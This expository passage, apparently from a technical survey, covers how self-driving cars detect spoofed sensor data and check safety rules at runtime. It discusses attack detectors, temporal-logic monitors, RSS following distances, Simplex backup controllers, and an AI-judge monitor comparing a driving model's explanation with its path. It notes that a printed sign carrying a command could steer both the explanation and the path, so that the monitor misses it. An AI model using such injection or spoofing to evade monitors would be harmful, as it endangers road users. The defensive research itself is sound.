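With three sensors and a majority vote, an attacker has to deceive two for either purpose. The vote only works if all three can normally detect the object, and sensors quite often disagree even when nobody is deceiving them. When Yu and colleagues based PhySense's three-dimensional boxes on lidar data, its accuracy was 85.6%, well below the camera version, mainly because Apollo's lidar software sometimes missed objects that nobody had interfered with. A rule that required all the sensors to agree would raise a false alarm each time this happened.

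Researchers have tested few attacks on systems that combine sensors, so there is little direct evidence of how much fusion helps. If a car waits for its sensors to agree before braking, the geometry of the problem suggests that fusion helps a good deal against phantoms but less against hidden objects.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Most of the scene checks need bounding boxes, labels or distances, which a system that turns sensor data directly into a driving path may not produce. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for such systems that needs only the camera images.

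They first measured how much camera attacks could harm two of these systems in the CARLA simulator. The driving score was the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each collision or traffic violation. A car that finished the route but hit another vehicle (0.6) and ran a red light (0.7) would score 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. One system scored 100 without an attack. Blurring every frame, to imitate the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser, reduced its score to 0.13. Blurring one frame in 11, about two a second, still reduced it to 36.

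The scores come from a single route and vary a lot. Under simulated electromagnetic interference of medium strength, the same system kept its perfect score when the attack hit every fourth frame but dropped to 21.6 when it hit every eleventh. Sahu's team suggests that the outcome depends on whether the coloured stripes happen to cover something important. The results show that occasional bad frames can cause a crash, but they don't show how often this would happen.

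The detector, AD², compares images from three cameras with overlapping views and compares each set with the one from 0.05 seconds earlier. It condenses every image into 64 numbers. One part of the network learns how the three views normally relate to each other, and another learns how they change over time. The detector outputs one of four labels: clean image, blur, electromagnetic interference, or an attack that alters pixels to create ghost objects.

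Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on about 11,000 examples and tested it on 4,450 from another route. AD² labelled all of the test examples correctly. An earlier detector reached 98.1% accuracy with a network about 20 times as large.

The perfect score on this test is weaker evidence than it seems. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but by the formula used earlier for accident-free miles, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3/1,780, or 0.17%. At 20 images a second, that would be two false alarms a minute. The rate could be even higher on other routes, because the examples all came from one simulated route. AD² had also trained on the same three attacks used in the test, and the simulated attackers did not know about it.

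AD² is therefore a classifier of known attacks. A strict anomaly detector learns only what normal data looks like, so in principle it can detect an attack that nobody has seen before. The team tried two detectors based on this idea, both using kernel principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in normal images. Each detector rebuilds a new image's features from those patterns, and a poor match suggests an anomaly.

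Both detectors caught every blurred image, but they missed every ghost-object attack and raised an alarm on almost every clean image. Their overall accuracy was about 40%, no better than a program that called every image clean, because 40% of the test images were clean. Blur changes the whole picture, whereas the detectors could not distinguish images altered by the other attacks from clean ones.

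Nobody can train a detector on attacks that do not exist yet, so protection against them has to come from a good description of normal data or from a physical rule. On this test, the detector that relied on a description of normal data failed, and the one with the perfect score had been trained on every kind of attack in the test.

### How the results compare

The most recent results in the table are from the 2025 road tests of lidar fingerprinting and the 2026 simulator tests of AD². Lidar fingerprinting, a protective feature, failed at realistic speed. The AD² detector succeeded, but its tests used no real camera or real attack. No system in the table has been shown to detect interference while running in a full-size self-driving car in traffic. The percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of tracked objects and others are shares of images, and each team chose its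 own attacks.

| Check | Input | Assumption | Reported performance | Test setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse fingerprinting, tested by Sato and colleagues (2025) | Lidar returns | The attacker cannot get past the pulse pattern | The attack hid a pedestrian 100% of the time at 40–70 m | Car with a human driver at 60 km/h on a private road |
| SAVIOR, Quinonez and colleagues (2020) | Position, speed and inertial readings | The motion model is accurate and the false change is large enough | More attacks detected, faster and with fewer false alarms than an earlier monitor | Drone and model car |
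| PercepGuard, Man and colleagues (2023) | Movement of boxes around objects | A false label leaves the object's movement unchanged | 99% detected, 5% false positives; 95.9% and 23.3% in a later test by Yu and colleagues | Recorded and simulated driving, with some real-world experiments |
| PhySense, Yu and colleagues (2024) | Camera images over time | The attacker cannot disguise size, texture and behaviour together | Over 99% detected, 0–5% false positives | Recorded and simulated driving, and video from a Tesla |
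| PhyScout, Xu and colleagues (2024) | Camera keypoints, reported position and objects | The camera image is reliable | Every type of attack tested was detected, in under 100 ms | Simulator and a small indoor robot |
| AD², Sahu and colleagues (2026) | Two successive images from each of three cameras | New attacks resemble those in training | All 4,450 examples labelled correctly | Simulator |

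## How are safety rules checked while the car drives?

Detectors of false sensor data test whether the car's picture of its surroundings is right. Other monitors test how the car drives by comparing its speed, position and braking with written safety rules. Checks against most of these rules rely on the car's picture of its surroundings being right.

### From a sentence to a formula

Take the rule "Whenever a pedestrian is near, the car promptly starts to brake." A computer can't check it until someone has put numbers on "near", "promptly" and "brake". Suppose engineers settle on 20 metres, one second and a deceleration of at least 2 m/s². If *d* is the distance to the nearest pedestrian and *b* is the car's deceleration, the rule becomes

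**G** (*d* ≤ 20 → **F**₍₀,₁₎ *b* ≥ 2).

**G** ("always") means that what follows must hold at every moment. **F** ("eventually") means that what follows must hold at some moment within the time range in the subscript, here zero to one second later. The arrow means "if ... then".

The rules are written in signal temporal logic. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Ničković, 2004) introduced this notation for quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. One timing condition can be nested inside another. An example in a later paper by Maler and Ničković requires a signal to drop below 1 within 600 time units of a trigger and then stay there for at least 300. A similar rule for a car might give it two seconds to return to the middle of its lane after a swerve and then require it to stay there for three seconds.

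Writing a rule this precisely tends to expose mistakes in it. A car that has stopped five metres from a pedestrian violates the formula above, because a stationary car cannot decelerate. The engineers would have to add the condition that the car is moving and decide whether a pedestrian behind a fence counts. Boufaied, Jukss and colleagues attribute the difficulty of writing such rules partly to the many features that can describe a signal's behaviour, and partly to differences in what the available languages can express, in *Signal-Based Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

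### Margins and unfinished verdicts

In this invented trace, a car approaches a pedestrian at 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The last column gives the verdict on a single obligation, which arises at 1.0 seconds, when the monitor first finds the pedestrian within 20 metres.

| Time (s) | Distance *d* (m) | Deceleration *b* (m/s²) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 26 | 0 | no obligation yet |
| 0.5 | 22 | 0 | no obligation yet |
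| 1.0 | 18 | 0 | not yet known |
| 1.5 | 14 | 1 | not yet known |
| 2.0 | 10.3 | 3 | met |

At 1.5 seconds the car has begun to slow down, but too gently to satisfy the rule, and it has half a second left, so the verdict is "not yet known". If *b* had stayed below 2 until the deadline passed, the verdict would have been "violated".

A monitor can also report by how much the car met or broke the rule. For the condition *b* ≥ 2, the margin is *b* − 2, which is negative if the condition fails. The monitor takes the highest margin before the deadline for "eventually" and the lowest margin at any moment for "always". The car's strongest braking before the deadline was 3 m/s², so it met this obligation by 1 m/s². If its strongest braking had been 1.5 m/s², it would have failed by 0.5 m/s².

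The margin makes an unfinished verdict more informative. At 1.0 seconds, the final margin could be between −2, if the car never brakes, and 6, if its brakes can reach 8 m/s². At 1.5 seconds, it can no longer be below −1. When a rule's conditions use different units, here metres and metres per second squared, engineers have to scale the margins before comparing them.

Early verdicts also help in testing, because a simulation can stop as soon as the car breaks the rule. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2017) found that stopping early saved far more computation than the monitoring used.

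### Properties that no finite drive can settle

Waiting longer does not always turn "not yet known" into an answer.

| Property | Could a finite drive confirm it? | Could a finite drive violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The car always stays below 50 km/h | No | Yes |
| The car eventually reaches its destination | Yes | No |
| Whenever a passenger asks to stop, the car eventually stops | No | No |
| The car brakes within one second of this warning | Yes | Yes |

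The rule about passengers is harder to check because nothing that happens in a finite time can show whether the car keeps it. A car that has ignored a request for an hour may still stop later, and one that has obeyed every request so far may ignore the next. A monitor for this rule would therefore report "not yet known" forever.

A property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite sequence of further events could show whether it is satisfied or violated. The rule about passengers is not monitorable, and the usual remedy is to add a deadline. If the car has to stop within 30 seconds of a request, one late stop violates the rule. The pedestrian rule already has a deadline, so the monitor can determine within a second whether the car has met each obligation.

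### A safe following distance

A monitor can check the pedestrian rule, but obeying it would not keep the pedestrian safe. A car moving at 8 metres per second that waits the full second before braking covers 8 metres, then needs another 16 to stop at 2 m/s². It travels 24 metres in total, and the pedestrian may have been only 20 metres away. The engineers in the example chose their threshold without checking that it was enough.

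In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driving technology company, calculate such distances. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), expresses five common-sense rules mathematically, starting with "Do not hit someone from behind."

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane, at speeds *v*ᵣ (rear) and *v*_f (front). In the worst case that the model considers, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can:

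1. The rear car takes a response time *ρ* to react, and might even be accelerating at a rate *a* until then. It covers *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *aρ*.
2. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*_min, and covers at most (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*_min) before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at *b*_max and covers *v*_f² / (2*b*_max).

The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

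*d*_min = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / (2*b*_min) − *v*_f² / (2*b*_max),

or zero if that is negative.

This compares only where the two cars stop, but the proof also rules out an earlier collision. The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so if their speeds are ever equal, the front car is slower from then on and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

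For two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 8 m/s², the calculation is:

| Stage | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car responds | 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s | 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.125 m |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s | 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 m |
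| Required gap | 10.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 m |

That distance is about two seconds of driving. If the gap falls below it, the rear car must respond within half a second and then brake at 4 m/s² or more until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. A car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front does not reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s².

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that this suits a monitor because it turns a question about the future into a condition on the car's current values. The actual gap minus the required gap also serves as a safety score. With an actual gap of 45 metres, the score is +4.6.

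The guarantee depends on the assumed parameters. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres instead of 25, and the 40.4-metre gap is five metres too short. Engineers could assume stronger braking to be safe, but this requires larger gaps. In the extreme case, they would treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which here requires a gap of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would not allow normal traffic flow, and want regulators to set reasonable values.

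Each rule also covers only one kind of situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, treats cars driving in the same direction and cars driving towards each other as separate cases, and assumes that a car has to stop and change gear to get from one to the other. Junctions, lane changes and pedestrians need rules of their own. Hasuo considers a complete set of rules a huge task, though he points out that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow.

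A monitor will not detect a fault that none of its rules covers. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty instructions that made it skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area or use up its travel budget. Three monitors that checked only for dangerous driving detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its journey detected 59% of them. With this monitor, 73% of journeys succeeded, compared with 44% without a monitor.

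### When the gap itself is false

The safe-distance check relies on the gap measured by the sensors. Suppose the true gap between the two cars is 30 metres but the sensors report 50. The monitor compares 50 with the required 40.4 and records a pass with 9.6 metres to spare, although the rear car is 10.4 metres too close. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car does only the minimum the rule requires, the rear car will hit the front car at about 9 metres per second (33 km/h), though it could still avoid the collision by braking harder.

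An error of this size is realistic for at least one sensor, since the striped patterns described earlier made an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away on one commercial stereo camera. Similarly, if the sensors measure the front car's speed as 25 metres per second when it is really 20, the required gap drops from 40.4 metres to 26.3.

One remedy is to add a margin for error to the rule. If the reported gap could be up to two metres too long, the monitor can require 42.4 metres instead of 40.4. Hasuo cites several attempts to make RSS tolerate errors in perception. A margin works for ordinary measurement error, but one large enough to cover a 20-metre deception would make the car keep 60.4 metres from everyone at this speed.

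Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately, by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data is then enough to validate sensing against a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. That figure depends on the subsystems failing independently, and an attacker can make them fail together.

### Rules about what a neural network sees

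While the car drives, a monitor cannot directly check a perception rule such as "The software detects every pedestrian," because it has no labelled right answers to compare with the software's output. A mathematical model of the street cannot supply those answers either. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), there can be considerable uncertainty even about how many people and vehicles are present.

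Perception-quality specifications check whether the software's output makes sense from one frame to the next. Signal temporal logic is awkward for this because it is designed for a fixed set of signals, and the number of objects in view keeps changing. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, a newer language for writing statements about every object in a frame and about where the objects are in two or three dimensions. It builds on Timed Quality Temporal Logic.

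A rule of this kind might require that when the software reports a pedestrian away from the edge of the image with a confidence of at least 0.7, it reports the same pedestrian in the next frame with at least 0.5. Suppose the confidence in four successive frames is 0.82, 0.79, no detection and 0.81. The missing detection in the third frame violates the rule, so the monitor can detect the fault without having to establish whether there was really a pedestrian.

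Such rules are best at catching flickering errors like this one. The rule would not flag a phantom that stays in view and moves smoothly. It would also miss a pedestrian whom an attack has hidden from the start, because it applies only to objects that the software has reported at least once.

### Using reference images instead of labels

These rules still need software that finds and labels objects. To write a rule about something the software has no label for, engineers have to build another detector. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this with embedding temporal logic, which lets engineers describe a condition by supplying pictures of it.

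A pretrained neural network, the encoder, turns each reference picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pictures of similar scenes tend to get similar numbers. While the robot operates, the monitor encodes each new camera image and measures how far its embedding is from the nearest reference embedding. If the distance is below a threshold, the condition counts as true. The engineer can combine such conditions with "always", "eventually" and "until".

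In one example, the rule is that a robot gripper must never grasp an object, and the reference pictures show the gripper without one in its grasp. The rule is broken when a camera image's distance from these pictures exceeds 0.409. Four successive images have distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin below the threshold shrinks from 0.082 to 0.006 over the first three images and turns negative in the fourth, which shows that the gripper has grasped the object.

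The threshold matters a great deal, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose it from labelled recordings. One maximises the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with recall (another name for the true positive rate) and equals 1 only if both are perfect. The other, conformal calibration, favours recall:

1. In each recording, take the frames in which the condition really holds and note the largest distance among them. Any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames.
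2. Sort these largest distances across all *n* recordings.
3. To accept a 10% risk of missing something, use the value in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up. With 40 recordings, that is the 37th smallest.

For a new recording, the monitor then has at least a 90% chance of catching every frame in which the condition holds. The proof assumes that the new recording comes from the same source as the old ones and doesn't differ from them systematically. An attacker who tampers with the camera image breaks that assumption. The guarantee also does not cover false positives.

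The team tested the method on a simulated vehicle moving around a small area, on simulated robot arms, and on recordings of real ones. None of the tests involved road traffic or an attacker.

- **Simulated vehicle:** For reaching a goal, conformal calibration raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For a corner that the vehicle had to avoid, precision was only about 0.7 with either threshold, so roughly three in ten positive verdicts were wrong.
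- **Simulated arms:** The average F1 score over three tasks was 0.82, against 0.79 and 0.75 for two other monitors that use embeddings. On the hardest task, sorting blocks by colour, it was 0.59.
- **Real arms:** On five recorded tasks, the average was 0.81, against 0.39 for a small vision-language model. The monitor got the order of events right in four of the five.

For the simulated vehicle, the method's verdicts were correct in over 96% of frames, but that figure overstates how well the method works, since the vehicle was presumably far from both the goal and the forbidden corner most of the time. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the distances are hard for people to interpret, and that the method works poorly if the encoder gives similar numbers to scenes that differ in relevant ways. For driving, it is still unclear whether an encoder can distinguish, for example, a pedestrian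 about to step off the kerb from one who is waiting.

### Comparing a model's reasoning with its path

Some newer driving models write a short explanation of what they are about to do, and that text can serve as a specification. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) built a monitor that checks whether the planned path matches the explanation. They studied Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with 10 billion parameters. It takes in camera images, writes an explanation and plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds. For example, it might write that the car will change lanes to the left because the traffic ahead is slow and there is a gap.

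The team collected 150 explanations, each paired with a path, in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives, and labelled them by hand. An explanation counted as reliable if it described the scene accurately, the manoeuvre was safe and the description justified the manoeuvre. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Of the 75 explanations about keeping in lane, 61 were reliable, compared with 16 of the 42 about changing lanes.

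Of the 100 paths with reliable explanations, 26 did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Finding these automatically is difficult because the explanation describes lanes and other cars, while the path is a list of coordinates. For example, one path matched its explanation, a nudge to the left around a rubbish bin, even though it ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been heading. This was because the road curved to the right. Measured from the middle of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left.

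The strongest version of the monitor therefore uses a detailed map to work out the car's position in its lane, and gives this to a second AI model, the judge, which scores how well the path fits the explanation. A simpler version gives the judge only the coordinates. The team tried four judges:

| Judge | F1 score, coordinates only | F1 score, with lane position | Typical time per check, with lane position |
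|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.82 | not measured |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

A monitor that used fixed phrases and no judge scored 0.38. Lane position helped every judge, and a small model given this information did better than the best large model without it. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor found 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms.

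Alpamayo produces a new plan every tenth of a second, and none of the four models could check plans that fast. Only Jev 1.14, which picks from a list of answers instead of writing text, came close, and it was the least accurate. Successive plans overlap, so a monitor may not have to check every one. Requiring two mismatches in a row before sounding an alarm increased Qwen3.5-4B's precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but reduced its recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

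A mismatch seems to be a warning sign. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matched paths. With lane position, the monitor caught those seven whichever judge it used, but it raised 18 to 38 alarms on the 91 safe paths. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, it flagged seven to ten. These are small numbers from one driving model in one simulator, and one person labelled most of the 150 pairs. The team ran the monitor on recorded plans, so nobody yet knows whether acting on its alarms would make a car safer.

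The method has a more basic weakness against interference, because the explanation and the path both come from the same camera images. If a printed sign carries a command to turn left, as in the *CHAI* experiments, the model's explanation may give the sign as the reason for turning left, and its planned path may also turn left. The monitor would then find no mismatch. A person reviewing the explanation might reject the turn as unsafe, but Yu, Feng and Elbaum relied on human labels for that judgement and left automating it to future work.

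## What can the car do when a check fails?

An alarm is only useful if the car then drives more safely than it would have without one. Engineers have the most complete answer for cases where the driving software makes a mistake but the sensors work properly. False sensor data is harder to deal with because the backup system may depend on the same data.

### A simple backup that can take over

Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a simple verified component can override a complex unverified one. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, trace it to the Simplex architecture of Lui Sha, one of their co-authors. The design has four parts:

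- a complex controller that drives well but that nobody has verified, such as a neural network
- a simple backup that engineers have verified, such as a program that only brakes
- a set of states from which the backup can still keep the car safe
- a switching rule that gives the backup control before the car leaves that set

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and the backup slows it at 5 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the backup can prevent a collision if it starts braking at least 40 metres away.

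Switching at 40 metres would be too late. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car can travel another six metres before it starts to slow down. It would have 34 metres left and would hit the obstacle at about 7.7 metres per second (28 km/h). The monitor therefore has to switch as soon as it measures less than 46 metres, or earlier if the complex controller might accelerate in the meantime.

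Tsai and Hariri's simulated journeys show the effect of switching late. One of their monitors checked only the current state of the journey instead of predicting later ones. It detected 41% of the faults, but the car completed no more journeys than it did with no monitor. By the time this monitor intervened, the journey was often hard to save.

### How a detector's guarantee sets a speed limit

The switching rule in this example depends on the distance to the obstacle. If the neural network has missed the obstacle, a backup that relies on the network's list of objects will not brake either.

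In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) looked at four fatal crashes involving automated driving with published investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier ahead. In the fourth, it ignored a pedestrian after reclassifying her. The team therefore gave the safety layer its own obstacle detector, which uses geometry instead of a neural network.

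The detector, called Depth Clustering, uses data from a rotating lidar with lasers stacked vertically. In each direction, the lidar measures a column of points that starts on the road near the car. The software calculates the slope between each point and the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, but it rises sharply where the column reaches the back of a vehicle. A change of more than 10 degrees marks the start of an obstacle. The software does not need to identify the obstacle, because the car has to avoid it whatever it is.

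This method is simple enough to analyse. If two beams hit an upright obstacle, the slope between those two points is 90 degrees. The slope has risen from 0 to 90 degrees in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, detection depends on how high the beam hits and how far away the last point on the road was.

The beams spread apart with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to be sure of detection. In *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), the same team calculated the minimum height at each distance and drew a straight line that is never below it. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

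*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*,

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the software's settings. This leads to a maximum safe speed in three steps:

1. A regulator decides the minimum height of obstacle that the car must always avoid.
2. The formula gives the greatest distance at which the detector is certain to find it, *x* = (*y* − *b*)/*k*. If the lidar's range is shorter, the range applies instead.
3. The car must drive slowly enough to stop within that distance, less a safety margin.

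With invented values of *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.25, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.75 metres high from 50 metres away, but one 0.5 metres high only from 25 metres. If *D* is the distance available for stopping, *a* the car's deceleration and *L* the delay before it brakes, the speed *v* has to satisfy *vL* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *D*. The maximum is

*v*_max = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In the team's simulation, the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 metres high. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, the maximum speed was 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h). This implies a stopping distance of only about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres. The delay covers only computation and seems too short for a real car, whose brakes also take time to act. A delay of 0.2 seconds would lower the maximum speed to about 59 km/h.

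While the car drives, the safety layer compares the obstacles it detects with those the neural network detects. If the network has missed one that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. These contained 7,565 labelled objects that posed a risk of collision, and an automatic comparison confirmed that the detector had found 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had found those too. In 153 cases they blamed an inaccurate label, and in the other ten the detector had split a vehicle into two boxes. Many of the objects are presumably the same vehicles labelled in successive frames, so the result is weaker evidence than finding 7,565 separate obstacles would be.

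They also ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. When the car started below the speed limit and the network missed the vehicle, the results were the same as if the car had braked from the first moment. When the car started above the limit, it crashed more often than if it had braked from the first moment.

The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away and that reflect enough light for the lidar to record. It also depends on the weather, because by the team's rule of thumb, haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. The shorter range would lower the speed limit.

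### Sharing information with the neural network

Perception Simplex can only respond to a missed obstacle with a full stop, and it sometimes stops for obstacles beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex, published in May 2026, tries to avoid unnecessary stops by letting the neural network and the safety layer exchange information. It chooses each action as follows:

1. The neural network proposes an action.
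2. The safety layer checks the action against its constraints. If the action passes, the car carries it out.
3. If the action fails, the safety layer tells the network which constraints it violated and asks for another.
4. If the new action passes, the car carries it out. Otherwise the safety layer uses its own safe action, such as braking.

The first theorem in the paper states that this procedure always returns an action that satisfies the safety constraints. It makes three assumptions:

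- **Sound checking:** An action that passes the check really does satisfy the constraints. The check may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.
- **An available backup:** The car starts in a set of states from which the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the car in the set.
- **Valid conditions:** The safety software is operating within its stated limits, so the first two assumptions hold at that moment.

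The proof is short. The car carries out the first proposal, the second proposal or the backup action. It carries out a proposal only if that proposal has passed a sound check, and the backup is safe by assumption.

The theorem's second assumption is that the backup action keeps the car in the safe set, but this assumption doesn't cover the network's actions. Whoever writes the constraints therefore has to rule out any action that takes the car to a place from which the backup can't stop in time, even if the action does no immediate harm. In the braking example, continuing at 20 metres per second with the obstacle 41 metres away is such an action. The constraints also have to allow for the time that the network needs to make a second proposal.

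Information can also pass from the neural network to the safety layer. Safety standards normally prohibit this, because an error in the network could then disable the check on it. Bansal and colleagues represent the software as a diagram with an arrow from each function to the functions that depend on it. A function's place in the diagram determines whether the safety layer may use its output.

| Relation to the network's obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? | Reason |
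|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither affects the other | Lane detection | Yes | A fault in the obstacle detector cannot spread to it |
| Upstream: the detector depends on it | Preparation of sensor data | No | One fault could mislead both the detector and the check on it |
| Downstream: it depends on the detector | Path planning | No | This would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

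Allowing lane information does carry a risk. Let *f*₁ be the chance that a lane-detection fault causes a dangerous action directly, *f*₂ the chance that an obstacle-detection fault does so without a safety layer, and *f*₃ the chance that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. If only obstacle detection fails, both versions of Simplex prevent the danger. If lane detection fails as well, the chances of a dangerous action are:

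- no safety layer: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- Perception Simplex: *f*₁
- Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

With invented values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, these come to 92%, 20% and 56%. The team accepts the higher risk because the guarantee never covered a double failure, and a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway.

However, two functions can count as independent even if they use the same sensor data. In the team's main experiments, a single neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from camera and lidar data. An attack may therefore be much more likely to make both functions fail than if they were truly independent.

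Those experiments used the CARLA simulator, in daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. The safety layer braked for obstacles in the car's own lane but only released the accelerator for those in the next lane.

| System | Crashes with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
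|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane information | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither safety system completed the route when the obstacle was in the car's own lane, because the test ended when the car stopped. The network in CARLA could not accept constraints, so the team tested the request for a second proposal in another simulator. There the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74%), usually by changing lanes early enough. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of communication in one system.

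### If the lidar data are false

Neither guarantee covers an attack on the lidar. *Perception Simplex* deals only with benign faults and excludes lidar spoofing. *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that all sensors provide correct and timely measurements. Neither paper analyses what would happen if the lidar were attacked, so the following is inference.

If an attacker hides a real obstacle from the lidar, the safety layer won't detect it and won't brake. The car might still brake if the neural network detects the obstacle with a camera, but the safety layer would add no protection.

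A phantom obstacle could be worse. Suppose the neural network correctly ignores a phantom wall because the cameras show an empty road. The safety layer uses only lidar, so it will detect an obstacle that is missing from the network's list. It can't distinguish this from a real wall that the network missed, so it will brake. The attack would then succeed because of the safety layer, although the network alone would have resisted it. In Synergistic Simplex, the network might be able to steer around the phantom instead, if there is room.

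The theorem remains true in both cases, but its assumptions no longer hold, and the algorithm doesn't check them. A monitor for false sensor data could check them, but the guarantee would then be only as good as the monitor. A second verified detector that uses another kind of sensor would have the same strengths and limits as sensor fusion.

### Driving without a suspect sensor

If a monitor has identified which sensor is wrong, the simplest response is to stop using that sensor. Aslam and colleagues propose a system in which several neural networks detect objects separately, and a voting program discards the results of any network that disagrees too much with the others about objects near the car's path. If a scene looks too different from the training data, the system is meant to switch to a simpler geometric detector, but the team has not yet tested this switch.

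Their road test shows the difficulty of voting with only two networks. In a car park, a Volkswagen ID.3 approached a box with a picture of a car on it. The camera network detected a truck, but the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. There was no majority, so the car made an emergency stop. Stopping was reasonable because the box was real, but the same disagreement would have stopped the car even if nothing had been there.

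The car can also replace a suspect reading with an estimate from its other sensors. If it distrusts its satellite position, it can calculate its movement from its speed and rate of turn. At 20 metres per second, a gyroscope error of 0.1 degrees per second causes a sideways error of about

½ × 20 × 0.00175 × *t*² metres

after *t* seconds. That is 0.4 metres after five seconds and 1.7 metres after ten. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it could leave its lane after about seven seconds. This is long enough to slow down or to find its position again with a camera and a map, but not to finish the journey.

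The estimate also needs a reliable starting point. Bulusu notes in *SoK: Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems* that attackers have designed false readings to look like ordinary sensor noise, which estimation software expects and accepts. If the position has drifted two metres from the true one before the alarm, an estimate that starts from the latest position will keep that error. Recovery software would have to go back to a position from before the attack and recalculate the movement since then, so it would need to know roughly when the attack began.

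Third, the car can keep using the sensor but allow for its errors. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) trained a second neural network to estimate which true states could have produced a given reading. The car then acts as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. For example, if the camera software reports a car 30 metres ahead and the true distance could be anywhere from 22 to 33 metres, the controller acts as if the distance were 22 metres.

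They proved that this keeps the car safe if the true state is always among the possibilities and any control action that is safe in the riskiest state is also safe in the others. Their second network learned the possibilities from about 5,000 examples, collected in three hours of simulated driving in different weather. On examples outside its training data, the true state was among the possibilities 91.2% of the time, so the proof's first condition did not always hold.

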